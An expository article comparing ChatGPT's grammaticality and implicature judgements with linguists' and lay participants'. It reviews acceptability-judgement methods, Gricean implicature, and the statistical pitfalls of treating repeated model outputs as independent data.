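# Grammaticality and implicature judgements of ChatGPT compared with linguists and lay participants

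## What are grammaticality and implicature judgements, and why ask a chatbot for them?

A grammaticality judgement is a speaker's verdict on whether a sentence is well formed in their language. An implicature judgement is a verdict on what a speaker conveys beyond the literal meaning of the words, such as whether someone who says "some of the guests left" also conveys that others stayed. Linguists use both as evidence for theories of grammar and meaning, drawing on their own intuitions and on experiments with lay participants, who are native speakers without training in linguistics. Since 2023, researchers have put the same questions to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, and to later models, and compared their answers with people's.

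### Grammaticality and acceptability

Many grammaticality judgements are easy. For example, English speakers accept "It seems to him that Kim solved the problem" and reject "He seems to that Kim solved the problem". Qiu, Duan and Cai (2024) put this pair and others to ChatGPT in *Grammaticality Representation in ChatGPT as Compared to Linguists and Laypeople*, taking their sentences from an earlier survey of 148 grammatical contrasts. A reader can guess what the second sentence is supposed to mean, but English does not let the person to whom something seems true become the subject of "seem" and leave "to" without an object. Linguists call two sentences that differ this little, one grammatical and one not, a minimal pair.

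A sentence is grammatical if it conforms to the rules of a speaker's mental grammar. Researchers can't observe this directly, but they can observe acceptability, which is how good the sentence sounds to a person. Acceptability depends partly on grammaticality, but also on the sentence's length, plausibility and style, and on how much memory it takes to process.

In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), the linguist Noam Chomsky assigned grammaticality to competence, which is a speaker's knowledge of the language, and acceptability to performance, which is the use of that knowledge in real situations. Performance is affected by false starts, lapses of attention and limits of memory. "I called the man who wrote the book that you told me about up" is clumsier than "I called up the man who wrote the book that you told me about", yet on Chomsky's account the rules of English give both the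 same interpretation. He thought grammaticality and acceptability were both matters of degree, but that their scales did not coincide, and he doubted that anyone would ever devise a test that picks out exactly the grammatical sentences.

The standard hard case is "The rat the cat the dog chased killed ate the malt", which most people cannot make sense of on a first reading. It can be built from "The rat ate the malt" in two steps. Adding a clause to say which rat gives "The rat the cat killed ate the malt", which is still fairly easy. Adding "the dog chased" to say which cat gives the full sentence. Both steps apply the same rule, which lets a clause modify a noun, and it is hard to state a natural rule of English that allows the step once but not twice. Linguists call the pattern centre-embedding, because each clause sits in the middle of another.

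Nearly the same content is easy to understand when the clauses follow one another, as in "This is the dog that chased the cat that killed the rat that ate the malt". The centre-embedded version seems harder because it strains memory. A reader meets three subjects before the first verb, then has to pair verbs with subjects in reverse order.

Hardt (2025), in *Sparks of Pure Competence in LLMs*, traces the rat sentence to a 1963 text by Chomsky and a co-author, who called it confusing and improbable but "perfectly grammatical". Qiu and colleagues describe a continuing debate over whether such sentences are ungrammatical or merely unacceptable. People hardly ever produce them, which gives the sceptics some support. Hardt cites a study of seven European languages that found almost no cases of three levels of centre-embedding in writing, or of two levels in speech. The case for calling the rat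 sentence grammatical therefore rests on the simplicity of the rules and hardly at all on what people say or find acceptable.

People also accept some ungrammatical sentences. "The patient who the nurse who the clinic had hired met Jack" is missing a verb for "the nurse". The complete version would end "had hired admitted met Jack". Edward Gibson and James Thomas found in 1999 that participants rated the incomplete sentence as acceptable as the complete one. Acceptability can therefore differ from grammaticality in either direction.

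Researchers mostly accept this. They ask whether a sentence is "acceptable", "sounds good" or is "possible", and infer grammaticality from the answers. Qiu and colleagues treat the two kinds of judgement as the same thing for their purposes. This does little harm with the "seems" pair, because the two sentences are alike in almost everything except the rule at issue. It matters a good deal for the rat sentence, because a chatbot that accepted it would agree with Chomsky and disagree with nearly every lay reader.

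### What is said and what is implicated

The study of implicature goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) imagined two people discussing a friend who has just started work at a bank. One asks how the friend is getting on, and the other replies that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The speaker said only that the friend has not been to prison, but suggested something else, perhaps that he is the sort of person whom a bank job would tempt. Grice called such a suggestion an implicature.

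Grice explained implicature by supposing that people in conversation normally cooperate. They try to give as much information as the purpose of the talk requires and no more (Quantity), to say only what they believe and have evidence for (Quality), to be relevant (Relation), and to be clear, brief and orderly (Manner). A listener who assumes that a speaker follows these maxims can work out what the speaker must have in mind. Suppose a driver standing by a stranded car says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner. Her answer would be irrelevant if she thought the garage was shut, and there is no sign that she is being unhelpful, so she presumably thinks it is open, or at least may be. She has conveyed this without saying it.

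If the garage turns out to be shut, what she said is still true and only the implicature is false. A speaker can also cancel an implicature without contradicting herself, as the passer-by would by adding "but it closes at six and it's gone seven". Cancellation is the usual way to tell an implicature from part of a word's meaning, though Allott (2018), in *Conversational implicature*, cautions that neither cancellation nor any other typical property of implicatures gives a fail-safe test.

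The garage remark carries its implicature only because of the stranded car. Grice called such implicatures particularized. Others are generalized, meaning that a form of words normally carries them unless the context blocks them. Someone who says "X is meeting a woman this evening" normally conveys that the woman is not X's wife, mother or sister, and the listener needs no special background to infer this. Generalized implicatures are convenient for experimenters, who can put one into a two-line dialogue and expect participants to notice it.

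Later theorists tried to manage with fewer principles than Grice's list. Laurence Horn reduced the maxims to two and Stephen Levinson to three, which Levinson labelled Q, I and M. Bultinck (2001), in *Review of Levinson, Presumptive Meanings*, illustrates them with Levinson's own scene of toy blocks:

- **Q-based:** "what isn't said, isn't". From "There's a blue pyramid on the red cube" a listener infers that there is no cone on the cube.
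- **I-based:** a simple description stands for the typical case. From the same sentence a listener infers that the pyramid touches the cube, with nothing in between.
- **M-based:** an unusual wording signals an unusual situation. From "The blue cuboid block is supported by the red cube" a listener infers that the block is not an ordinary cube.

### "Some" and "or"

Most of the experiments on chatbots concern scalar implicature, a Q-based implicature in which a speaker uses a weaker word and the listener infers that a stronger one does not apply. For example, "some" is weaker than "all", and "or" is weaker than "and".

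"Some athletes smoke" has a literal reading, that some and possibly all athletes smoke, and an enriched reading, that some but not all do. A listener gets from the literal reading to the enriched one roughly as follows. The speaker said "some", though "all" would have been just as short and more informative. A cooperative speaker who believed that all athletes smoke would have said "all", so this speaker does not believe that. If the speaker also knows the facts, then some athletes do not smoke.

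That last step works only if the speaker knows whether the stronger statement is true. In another of Grice's examples, someone asks where a friend lives and is told "Somewhere in the South of France". The listener can sensibly conclude that the speaker does not know which town. When a weak statement is a sign of ignorance, it gives the listener no reason to deny the stronger one.

"Or" works the same way. On the literal reading, "Ann ordered soup or salad" means that she ordered at least one of them. The enriched reading adds that she did not order both, because the speaker could have said "and" if she had. The two readings differ only when Ann ordered both, in which case the sentence is true on the literal reading and false on the enriched one.

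| Sentence | Situation | Literal reading | Enriched reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Some athletes smoke" | No athlete smokes | False | False |
| "Some athletes smoke" | Some smoke and some do not | True | True |
| "Some athletes smoke" | Every athlete smokes | True | False |
| "Ann ordered soup or salad" | She ordered neither | False | False |
| "Ann ordered soup or salad" | She ordered one of them | True | True |
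| "Ann ordered soup or salad" | She ordered both | True | False |

To find out which reading a participant has adopted, an experimenter therefore describes a situation where the stronger word would be true and asks whether the sentence with the weaker word is true or false.

Neither answer is a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports the literal reading of "some" by noting that "Some athletes smoke; indeed, all do" is not a contradiction, so "not all" cannot be part of what "some" means. Everyday use also supports the literal reading of "or", which allows both options to be true. If a notice says that rain or snow will stop the match, nobody expects play to go ahead when it rains and snows together. The enriched reading is legitimate too, because it is very often what the speaker wants the listener to understand.

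Some linguists object to dividing meaning into a literal layer and an enriched one. Bultinck argues that a word's meaning lies in its use, and that since "three" in real texts means exactly three and hardly ever "at least three", the "exactly" reading is the basic one. The objection has had some effect on the treatment of numerals. Horn stopped applying his account to them, though he kept it for other scalar words, and Levinson conceded that numerals make a poor test of the theory. An experiment, though, only requires that competent speakers can take "some" and "or" either way, and the athletes and weather examples seem to show this whichever theory of word meaning is right.

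### How a model comes to answer such questions

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each word that might come next in a text. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which may be words or parts of words.) Developers train it on a huge amount of text, adjusting the network so that it assigns a higher probability to the word that actually came next. After "It seems to him", a trained model will assign a substantial probability to "that" and almost none to "carburettor". Multiplying the probabilities of successive words gives the probability of the whole sentence, which some researchers use in place of a judgement.

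At this stage the model can do little except continue text. Given a question about a sentence, it may well produce another question, as if it were writing an exam paper. Post-training turns it into a chat model. Developers train it further on example conversations and reward answers that human raters prefer or that pass automatic checks. With many recent models, they also reward long reasoning that leads to correct answers. A researcher can then ask the model to rate a sentence from 1 to 7 and expect a number back. Asking for a judgement in words like this is called metalinguistic prompting.

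The number is a report about the sentence and can be wrong. Chomsky argued that speakers have mastered a grammar but that what they say about their knowledge may be inaccurate, and that a theory of grammar has to describe the knowledge itself. There is no obvious reason to trust a chatbot's reports more than people's.

### What the comparison is for

One reason to ask a chatbot for these judgements is theoretical. Qiu and colleagues relate their experiments to a dispute that began in 2023, when Steven Piantadosi argued that large language models are genuine models of human linguistic cognition, while Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull argued that they differ fundamentally from people. Nobody designed these models around the hierarchical sentence structure that linguists describe. If their judgements still match those of linguists on subtle contrasts, then a general learning procedure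 and a great deal of text were enough to produce those judgements, though it is harder to say whether they were enough to produce the same knowledge.

Hardt suggested that a model may not share human memory limits, in which case its behaviour could reveal competence more cleanly than human behaviour does. He gave several models centre-embedded sentences such as "The teacher the student the driver hit saw is happy" and asked who hit whom. With five worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, answered every question about the innermost clause correctly at two levels of embedding and 84.5% of them at four levels, far beyond what people can manage. Its accuracy at four levels fell to 41% when he asked about the next clause out. He also asked whether sentences of this kind were grammatical, mixing in some with a missing verb, and GPT-4 did no better than chance until the prompt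 contained ten examples. Hardt thought it premature to speak of pure competence, which seems right. The results also show that a model can interpret a construction well without being able to judge reliably whether it is grammatical.

One practical reason to ask a chatbot is that a linguist who could use it as an informant could try out hundreds of sentences in an afternoon, before recruiting anyone. Another is that many people already rely on chatbots without having checked them. Qiu and colleagues point out that language learners who get writing help from chatbots often credit them with an expert's knowledge of grammar, and that researchers who run psychological experiments on chatbots expect them to understand written instructions as a native speaker would.

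A chatbot that stands in for lay participants should reproduce their ratings, including their trouble with the sentence about the rat and the cat. A learner benefits more from a model that agrees with experts and catches the missing verb that ordinary readers overlook.

### Two different comparisons

For grammaticality, linguists label each test sentence grammatical, ungrammatical or marginal. For example, "Ginny remembered to have bought the beer" is marginal compared with "Ginny remembered to bring the beer". A researcher can therefore score a chatbot against the linguists on each contrast. Scoring it against lay participants who rated the same sentences may give a different result.

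Implicature has no such answer key. Linguists' theory predicts which readings a sentence has and which circumstances should make the enriched one more or less likely. It does not determine which reading a person must choose when every athlete smokes, because both are possible. Only an experiment can show how often people choose each one, so the human comparison group consists of lay participants. A single "true" or "false" from a chatbot therefore reveals very little. Researchers have to look at how often it gives each answer over many trials, and at whether the proportions shift with the context as people's do.

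## How well do linguists and lay speakers agree about grammaticality?

Most of the grammaticality labels that researchers score chatbots against began as one linguist's judgement. In a typical syntax article, the author makes up an example, decides whether it sounds acceptable, perhaps asks a few colleagues, and marks it with an asterisk if it sounds bad. Critics have complained about this practice for decades, partly because a linguist with a theory to defend may start to hear sentences the way the theory predicts. Thomas Wasow and Jennifer Arnold wrote in 2005 that the journals were full of "highly questionable data".

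Defenders of linguists' judgements have had two main replies. One, recounted in *The reliability of acceptability judgments across languages* (Linzen and Oseki, 2018), is that colleagues and reviewers get several chances to object before a judgement is published. The other is that many contrasts are too large to need a second opinion. English speakers clearly reject "The bear snuffleds", for example, but this leaves open how many published contrasts are as obvious. Some linguists also think that training helps, because an expert may be better at ignoring a rare word or an implausible story and attending to the grammar.

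### A random sample of published contrasts

Earlier checks of published judgements used a few hand-picked examples, which can show that some judgements are doubtful but not how many. Sprouse, Schütze and Almeida (2013), in *A comparison of informal and formal acceptability judgments using a random sample*, drew theirs at random from *Linguistic Inquiry*, a leading journal of theoretical syntax whose authors relied almost entirely on informal judgements. The researchers estimated that the volumes from 2001 to 2010 contained about 3,635 English examples, of which about 1,743 concerned only a sentence's acceptability. They excluded the rest, which involved such things as what a sentence could mean, whom a pronoun referred to, or intonation.

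They took 150 sentences that the original authors had marked as bad or doubtful and paired each with a better sentence that differed as little as possible. The articles supplied 119 of the better sentences, and the researchers built the other 31 from the surrounding discussion. They then wrote further pairs with the same structure and different words, to make eight for each phenomenon. Alongside the "seems" pair about Kim, for example, they had "It appears to her that Kyle cheated on his homework" and "She appears to that Kyle cheated on his homework". Two phenomena turned out to repeat others, which left 148. (The researchers' manuscript, which gives results for every phenomenon, had caught only one of the repeats, so its totals run to 149.)

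The researchers recruited 936 lay participants, 312 for each of three tasks, through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. They discarded the answers of 21 people who did not confirm that they had grown up in the United States with English-speaking parents. Participants saw only one version of each sentence type. Each person judged a third of the phenomena, so about 100 people judged each phenomenon in each task.

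### The three tasks

In magnitude estimation, participants rate a sentence relative to a reference sentence scored 100. Qiu and colleagues later gave ChatGPT the reference "Who said my brother was kept tabs on by the FBI?", which is clumsy but intelligible. A participant who finds "Ginny remembered to bring the beer" twice as acceptable as the reference answers 200, and one who finds "Ginny remembered to have bought the beer" half as acceptable answers 50. Psychologists devised the method to measure sensations such as loudness, and participants usually practise by judging the lengths of lines. In principle the method allows very fine distinctions, but people seem to treat the task as a rating scale with no upper limit rather than use the reference sentence as a unit of measurement, perhaps because it is unclear what zero acceptability would be.

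In the simpler Likert task, a participant sees a sentence such as "Ginny remembered to have bought the beer" on its own and rates it from 1 ("least acceptable") to 7 ("most acceptable").

In the forced-choice task, participants see both sentences about Ginny together and pick the more acceptable one. In the survey, 102 of 103 people picked the one with "to bring". Direct comparison makes small differences easier to detect, but it doesn't show how acceptable either sentence is, because participants have to choose one even if both are unacceptable.

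### From ratings to a convergence rate

The convergence rate is the share of phenomena on which participants favour the sentences that linguists call grammatical. Researchers can use several criteria to decide whether participants did so for a given phenomenon. Participants favoured "It seems to him that Kim solved the problem" over "He seems to that Kim solved the problem" by all of these criteria.

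Each participant in the Likert task rated one of the eight better sentences of this type and one of the eight worse ones. Some people give high ratings freely and others never go above 5, so Sprouse and colleagues first converted every rating to a z-score. They subtracted the participant's average rating and divided by the standard deviation of that participant's ratings. If someone's ratings average 4 with a standard deviation of 2, a 6 becomes +1 and a 2 becomes −1.

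The simplest test compares lay participants' mean ratings of the sentences linguists judged better and worse. The better sentences averaged 0.97 and the worse ones −1.00, so lay participants and linguists agree. However, a difference of 0.01 in the same direction would have counted equally as agreement, and about half of the phenomena would have passed even if linguists had assigned their asterisks at random.

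A t-test checks whether the difference is larger than chance would normally produce. It takes the difference between each participant's two ratings and calculates

$$t = \frac{\bar{d}}{s_d/\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\bar{d}$ is the average difference, $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences and $n$ is the number of participants. By convention the result is significant if a value of t this extreme would turn up less than 5% of the time when there was really no difference. For the "seems" pair the figure is 1% or less. A one-tailed test looks only for a difference in the direction the linguists predicted, while a two-tailed test can also find that participants significantly prefer the sentence with the asterisk. In forced choice, a sign test does the same job by treating the choices as coin tosses. Here 98 of 104 people chose the better sentence, and the chance of so lopsided a result from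 a fair coin is less than one in a billion billion.

The t-test gives some assurance that other people would react the same way to these sentences, but not that the result would hold for other sentences with the same structure. A mixed-effects model treats both the participants and the sentences as random samples. In outline, it breaks each rating down into an overall average, an effect of grammaticality, an adjustment for the participant, an adjustment for the particular sentence, and noise. If the sentences vary a lot, stronger evidence is needed to attribute the difference to grammaticality. The "seems" pair passes this test too, again at 1% or less.

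The last test is the Bayes factor, the probability of the observed ratings if there is a difference divided by their probability if there is none. Sprouse and colleagues counted a value above 3 as convergence. The Bayes factor for the "seems" pair on the Likert scale was about 2 × 10³².

They repeated this for every phenomenon and obtained the following convergence rates, in per cent. Where a cell has two figures, the higher one includes results that just missed the threshold.

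| Task | Comparison of means | One-tailed test | Two-tailed test | Mixed-effects model | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude estimation | 99 | 93 | 92–93 | 85–87 | 89–90 |
| Likert | 97 | 93 | 93 | 87–89 | 89–90 |
| Forced choice | 97 | 94–95 | 94 | 95 | 94 |

The tests give different results mainly on phenomena where the preference is weak or uneven. One example is "Max may have been studying, but Jason may have done so too", which linguists consider worse than the version with "been doing so". On the Likert scale, the two versions averaged 0.10 and 0.29. The difference was significant in the t-test (p = .03) but not in the mixed-effects model (p = .10), and the Bayes factor of 0.8 very slightly favoured no difference. The Bayes factor can differ from the t-test because it also takes into account how well the alternative hypothesis, that there is a difference, predicts the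 data. That hypothesis allows for large differences as well as small ones, so a tiny observed difference does little to support it.

Another example is "The man that he gave the creeps last night to is over there", which linguists reject in favour of "gave the creeps to last night". Its Likert ratings were clearly lower, with a Bayes factor of about 300,000, but the mixed-effects model gave a p-value of .49. The most likely explanation is that the difference was large for some of the eight sentence pairs and small for others. The model treats the sentences as a random sample, which makes a false alarm less likely but a real difference easier to miss. Sprouse and colleagues doubted that this caution was necessary, because they had constructed and matched their sentences deliberately.

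Their best estimate of agreement is 95%, with a margin of error of a little over five percentage points. It comes from the forced-choice task, analysed with the mixed-effects model. They reasonably preferred forced choice because linguists usually work by comparing two sentences, and because it is the most sensitive of the three tasks. But the estimates in the table range from 85% to 99%, even though they all come from the same sentences and the same pool of participants. A gap of ten points between two studies could therefore come entirely from the choice of task and test.

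### What convergence leaves out

On the preferred analysis, participants significantly preferred the sentence linguists accept for 141 of the 149 phenomena in the manuscript. For four phenomena, they significantly preferred the sentence linguists reject. For example, linguists accept "There is likely to appear a man" and reject "There is likely a man to appear", but 65 of 100 participants chose the second. Participants showed no clear preference on the other four. In one of these, "To whom did you give what?", which the original article marks with an asterisk, got 46 votes and "What did you give to whom?" got 54.

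Linguists hearing what they wanted to hear does not explain at least one of these cases. In a 2003 article, Colin Phillips marked "Wallace stood more buckets in the garage than Gromit did in the basement" as nearly unacceptable, but lay participants clearly preferred sentences of this kind to the supposedly better ones. Phillips later pointed out that their verdict might help his theory, because his own judgement had created a problem he had to explain away. The lay participants may also be wrong, since someone who reads an odd sentence without the intended intonation can easily misread it. We cannot tell from a convergence rate which group is right, and even where the two groups agree, they might both be reacting to something other than grammar.

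Lay participants can count as agreeing with linguists about a phenomenon even when many of them disagree with each other. For example, 68 of 104 people preferred "How likely to win the race is John?" to "How likely to be a riot is there?", which counts as agreement with the linguists even though about a third of the participants did not share that preference.

Agreement is weaker for single sentences than for pairs. Sprouse and colleagues looked for the cut-off score that best separated the sentences linguists had marked with asterisks from the unmarked ones. The best cut-off still misclassified 27 of 285 sentences with Likert ratings and 28 with magnitude estimation, or just under 10%. For example, "There has been a man considered sick" has no asterisk, but participants gave it a poor average score of −0.33, even though 103 of 104 preferred it to "There has been considered a man sick". Some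 of this mismatch may reflect differences between linguists in how freely they use asterisks. Whatever the cause, the weaker agreement on single sentences makes a test that asks for a verdict on one sentence at a time harsher than one that asks for a choice between two.

### How reliable and sensitive the tasks are

One contrast appears twice in the manuscript's list because two articles had used it, which gives a small, accidental test of reliability. In one group, 1 of 100 participants preferred "I told you that Bill when we met will come to the party" to the normal word order, and in the other, 2 of 104 did.

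Langsford, Perfors and colleagues (2018) tested reliability systematically in *Quantifying sentence acceptability measures*. They took one pair of sentences for each of the 150 original examples and had people judge some of these sentences twice, with a spot-the-difference puzzle in between to make them forget their first answers. They also gave the tasks to new participants. Their Likert scale had five unnumbered buttons instead of seven numbered ones, and their forced-choice task let people say the two sentences were equally acceptable.

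| Task | Pairs with no significant difference at first | Verdict changed with the same people | Verdict changed with new people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 11 | 13 | 15 |
| Likert | 24 | 11 | 17 |
| Magnitude estimation (z-scores) | 35 | 15 | 21 |

All the changes in the table were between a significant difference and no significant difference, so none reversed a preference. The tasks differed in how often they detected a preference, but not significantly in how often verdicts changed. The Likert scores correlated at 0.94 with those from 2013, even though the participants and the number of buttons were different. Langsford and colleagues also compared the Likert scores with a scale inferred only from choices between random pairs of sentences, and the two agreed about as well as two runs of the same task. This suggests that limiting people to a few buttons does not distort their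 judgements much.

A drawback of forced choice is that participants favoured the sentence that linguists reject on 14 of the 150 pairs, compared with at most two pairs on any other measure. On one pair they preferred "There are leaves green" to "There are leaves burnt", probably because leaves are usually green. This preference was no longer significant with new participants. Langsford and colleagues used only one pair per phenomenon, so incidental wording could determine the result. Sprouse and colleagues used eight pairs per phenomenon and found only four such reversals.

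An experiment's sensitivity, or statistical power, is its chance of detecting a real difference. Sprouse and Almeida (2017), in *Design sensitivity and statistical power in acceptability judgment experiments*, estimated it for these three tasks and a yes–no task by simulating experiments with 5 to 100 participants on 50 phenomena. An earlier version of that work found that forced choice was the most sensitive task for comparing two sentences, and that Likert ratings and magnitude estimation were about equally sensitive. For example, in the 2013 survey, "The game was played shoeless" averaged −0.68 in magnitude estimation and "The game was played wearing no shoes" averaged −0.67, but when participants saw the two together, 69 of 103 chose the second. Some apparent disagreements with linguists in the rating tasks therefore probably arose because those tasks weren't sensitive enough to detect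 participants' real preferences.

### Harder contrasts and other languages

The significance of the 95% convergence rate depends on how hard the contrasts were. Linzen and Oseki point out that the random sample included many contrasts that no one would dispute, such as "I hate eating sushi" against "I seem eating sushi". Such pairs raise the convergence rate without testing the judgements that critics doubt. Linzen and Oseki also suspect that judgements about English get more scrutiny than those about other languages, because so many linguists speak English well enough to object.

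They therefore went through the literature on their native languages, Hebrew and Japanese, and picked 14 published contrasts in each that they found questionable, along with four obvious ones. One Hebrew contrast concerned whether the Hebrew for "cow Swiss brown" sounds better than the Hebrew for "cow brown Swiss". They recruited 76 Hebrew speakers and 98 Japanese speakers through Facebook to rate the sentences. Half of the questionable Hebrew contrasts and a third of the Japanese ones failed to replicate.

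Linzen and Oseki chose these contrasts because they looked doubtful, so the figures do not mean that half of published Hebrew judgements are wrong. One of the articles they used contains more than a hundred Hebrew examples, and they tested three of them. They did not run the same test on doubtful English contrasts, so the idea that English judgements are more reliable is plausible but untested. The experiments do support the claims that convergence can be far below 95% on doubtful contrasts and that a linguist who speaks the language can often tell which contrasts those are.

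Evidence on whether linguistic training affects judgements is mixed. Langsford and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Jennifer Culbertson and Steven Gross in which experts and non-linguists largely agreed, and a 2010 study by Ewa Dąbrowska as evidence that the choice of participants affects the results. Sprouse and colleagues suggested testing each disputed phenomenon on people with different amounts of syntactic training, but knew of nobody who had done so. The Hebrew and Japanese results are a reason not to expect a clean split between experts and everyone else, since the people who first doubted those published judgements were also linguists.

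## How closely do ChatGPT's grammaticality judgements match theirs?

Qiu and colleagues gave ChatGPT the sentences from the 2013 survey and had it do all three tasks. Their article came out as a preprint in 2024 and in the journal *Humanities and Social Sciences Communications* in May 2025. Both versions report that ChatGPT agreed with linguists on 73% to 95% of the phenomena, depending on the task and the statistical test, with 89% as the best single estimate. Both also use the same model, which Qiu and colleagues identify only as the "Feb 13" version. This means February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT's release, when it ran on GPT-3.5.

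### Fifty sessions for every sentence

The 148 phenomena supply 2,355 different sentences, or 2,368 items with repeats. For each of the two rating tasks, a script entered every item into ChatGPT 50 times, each time in a new session, which produced about 118,000 ratings per task. People in the 2013 survey worked through 50 items in a row. Qiu and colleagues gave ChatGPT one item per session so that earlier answers could not affect later ones, and because it had sometimes lost track of its instructions in longer sessions.

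ChatGPT was prompted to "serve as a linguist". For magnitude estimation, the prompt then gave the sentence about the FBI a score of 100 and listed seven sentences to rate against it. The first six were for practice, ranging from "What kind of movies do you like the best?" to "The dog small the is cat species of big", and only the seventh counted. ChatGPT had to answer with just seven numbers.

ChatGPT's task differed from the one people did in the survey. The prompt told ChatGPT to score better sentences above 100 but did not ask for multiples of the reference score. This omission probably did little harm, because people tend to ignore the multiples anyway. Asking ChatGPT to play a linguist is a bigger worry, because lay participants gave their own reactions. A model imitating an expert might match lay ratings less well than the same model answering as an ordinary speaker.

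In the forced-choice task, the script presented 1,184 sentence pairs, with the grammatical sentence on top in half of them, and collected 59,200 answers. Qiu and colleagues discarded 709 answers that did not follow the instructions, such as those calling both sentences equally grammatical.

### The results by task

| | Magnitude estimation | Likert | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between ChatGPT and lay participants | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
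| ChatGPT's preference for grammatical sentences | 0.91 | 1.12 | chosen 88% of the time |
| Lay participants' preference for grammatical sentences | 1.06 | 1.13 | chosen 89% of the time |

Each preference in the rating columns is the gap between the average z-scores of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, as estimated by a mixed-effects model. On the Likert scale, the gap is practically the same for ChatGPT and for people. In magnitude estimation, ChatGPT's gap is smaller. Qiu and colleagues describe this as more conservative rating and suspect that ChatGPT silently repaired some of the ungrammatical sentences.

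ChatGPT and lay participants distinguished the two kinds of sentence equally well on average, but their ratings had a correlation of 0.72, which means that one group's ratings account for only about half of the variation in the other's (0.72² is 0.52). Langsford and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between two separate groups of people. Some of ChatGPT's shortfall comes from noise in the human data, since only about 13 people rated each sentence. But noise seems unlikely to explain all of it, and ChatGPT and lay participants must have disagreed about many sentences.

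To compare ChatGPT with linguists, Qiu and colleagues used the same five tests as the 2013 survey. They also reran the tests on the original human data with up-to-date software. The convergence rates below are percentages and exclude results that just missed the threshold.

| Test | Magnitude estimation: ChatGPT | Magnitude estimation: people | Likert: ChatGPT | Likert: people | Forced choice: ChatGPT | Forced choice: people |
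|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of means | 94 | 99 | 95 | 97 | 90 | 97 |
| One-tailed test | 91 | 92 | 95 | 93 | 88 | 94 |
| Two-tailed test | 91 | 89 | 94 | 90 | 88 | 94 |
| Mixed-effects model | 73 | 86 | 75 | 87 | 89 | 91 |
| Bayes factor | 89 | 88 | 94 | 88 | 88 | 94 |

Like Sprouse and colleagues, the researchers took the mixed-effects result in forced choice as the best estimate. This gives 89% for ChatGPT and 91% for lay participants, a difference of four phenomena out of 148. The 91% comes from the re-analysis. Sprouse and colleagues originally reported 95% for people on this test, which would put ChatGPT six points behind.

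The headline also doesn't show how much the results vary from row to row. ChatGPT agrees with linguists more often than lay participants do when the Likert ratings are analysed with t-tests, but less often when the same ratings are analysed with a mixed-effects model (on 75% of phenomena, compared with 87% for lay participants).

### Why fifty runs of one model are not fifty people

The t-tests flatter ChatGPT because they treat every rating as fresh evidence. Suppose that ChatGPT's ratings of eight grammatical sentences average 0.3 higher than its ratings of the eight ungrammatical ones, and that within each set the ratings have a standard deviation of 0.6. With one rating per sentence,

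$$t = \frac{0.3}{0.6\sqrt{2/8}} = 1.0$$

which is nowhere near significant. Now suppose that ChatGPT rates each sentence 50 times and gives the same number every time. This adds no information about the construction, but there are now 400 ratings on each side, and

$$t = \frac{0.3}{0.6\sqrt{2/400}} \approx 7.1$$

which is overwhelmingly significant. If the repeated ratings vary a little, the inflation is smaller. With $m$ ratings per sentence, t is too large by a factor of roughly

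$$\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the share of the variation that comes from differences between sentences rather than between repeated ratings of one sentence. With 50 ratings and a $\rho$ of 0.5, t is still five times too large. The human data suffer much less, because there are only about 13 ratings per sentence and they come from different people who disagree with each other. With a $\rho$ of 0.2, the factor would be 1.8.

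A mixed-effects model corrects for this by treating the eight sentences as a small sample, and under it ChatGPT's rate on the rating tasks falls by almost 20 points. In magnitude estimation, ChatGPT failed the test on 40 phenomena, about a quarter of the total. On 31 of those it still agreed with the linguists on average, rating the grammatical sentences higher, but its preference was too uneven across the eight examples to pass. People passed more often, even though their ratings are fewer and noisier, which should make the test harder for them. So ChatGPT's ratings probably depended more than people's on the wording of the particular sentence and less on the construction.

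The number of phenomena on which ChatGPT preferred the sentences that linguists reject is inflated in the same way. Each table cell lists the results for magnitude estimation, Likert and forced choice, in that order.

| Phenomena with the preference reversed | ChatGPT | Lay participants |
|---|---|---|
| By average or majority alone | 9, 7, 15 | 2, 5, 4 |
| Significant in a two-tailed test | 7, 7, 10 | 2, 2, 3 |
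| Significant in a mixed-effects model | 0, 2, 6 | 2, 0, 2 |

On the two-tailed tests, ChatGPT reversed the linguists' verdict about three times as often as people did. Under the mixed-effects model, this difference appears only in the forced-choice task, not in the rating tasks. ChatGPT seems to have had more reversals than people, since the raw averages differ in the same direction in every task. But significance tests on 400 near-copies are a poor guide to how many of the reversals would recur with new sentences.

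### Odds of a billion to one

In the forced-choice task, ChatGPT picked the grammatical sentence 88% of the time and people picked it 89% of the time. Qiu and colleagues fitted a mixed-effects model to these choices and estimated the log-odds of picking the grammatical sentence as 21.24 for ChatGPT and 3.12 for people. The estimate for people corresponds to a 96% chance of picking the grammatical sentence, but the estimate for ChatGPT corresponds to about one mistake in 1.7 billion choices, which is not credible because ChatGPT was wrong 12% of the time.

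This is because the estimate describes a typical pair, while accuracy is an average over all pairs. ChatGPT tended to give the same answer to a pair in nearly every run. If it picks the grammatical sentence 50 times out of 50, the best-fitting log-odds are infinite, and if it picks the other one 50 times, they are minus infinity. The statistical model can fit such data only if the log-odds vary enormously between pairs. For example, if they were spread around 21.24 with a standard deviation of about 18, roughly 88% of the pairs would be above zero, which would match the overall accuracy. People's answers to each pair are more evenly divided, so their estimate stays in a normal range.

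The number therefore shows that ChatGPT was consistent and right on most pairs, but it is not evidence that ChatGPT knew English grammar better than the people did. ChatGPT chose the grammatical sentence more often than people did on 457 pairs, less often on 168, and equally often on 559. It did slightly better on many pairs where a few people had made mistakes, and much worse on a smaller number where it was wrong nearly every time.

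ChatGPT's all-or-nothing answers also cast some doubt on the 89% estimate. It favoured the grammatical sentences on 133 phenomena, and 131 of these results were significant in the mixed-effects model. A test that really took eight pairs as its sample should find fewer significant results. If each pair counted once, a two-tailed sign test would require all eight to go the same way, since seven out of eight gives a p-value of .07. It is probably safer to read the 89% as the share of phenomena on which ChatGPT favoured the grammatical sentences more often than not. Of the remaining 17 phenomena (11%), ChatGPT significantly reversed the linguists' verdict on only six, although Qiu and colleagues write at one point that it reversed all of them.

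### Pairs on which ChatGPT and people chose differently

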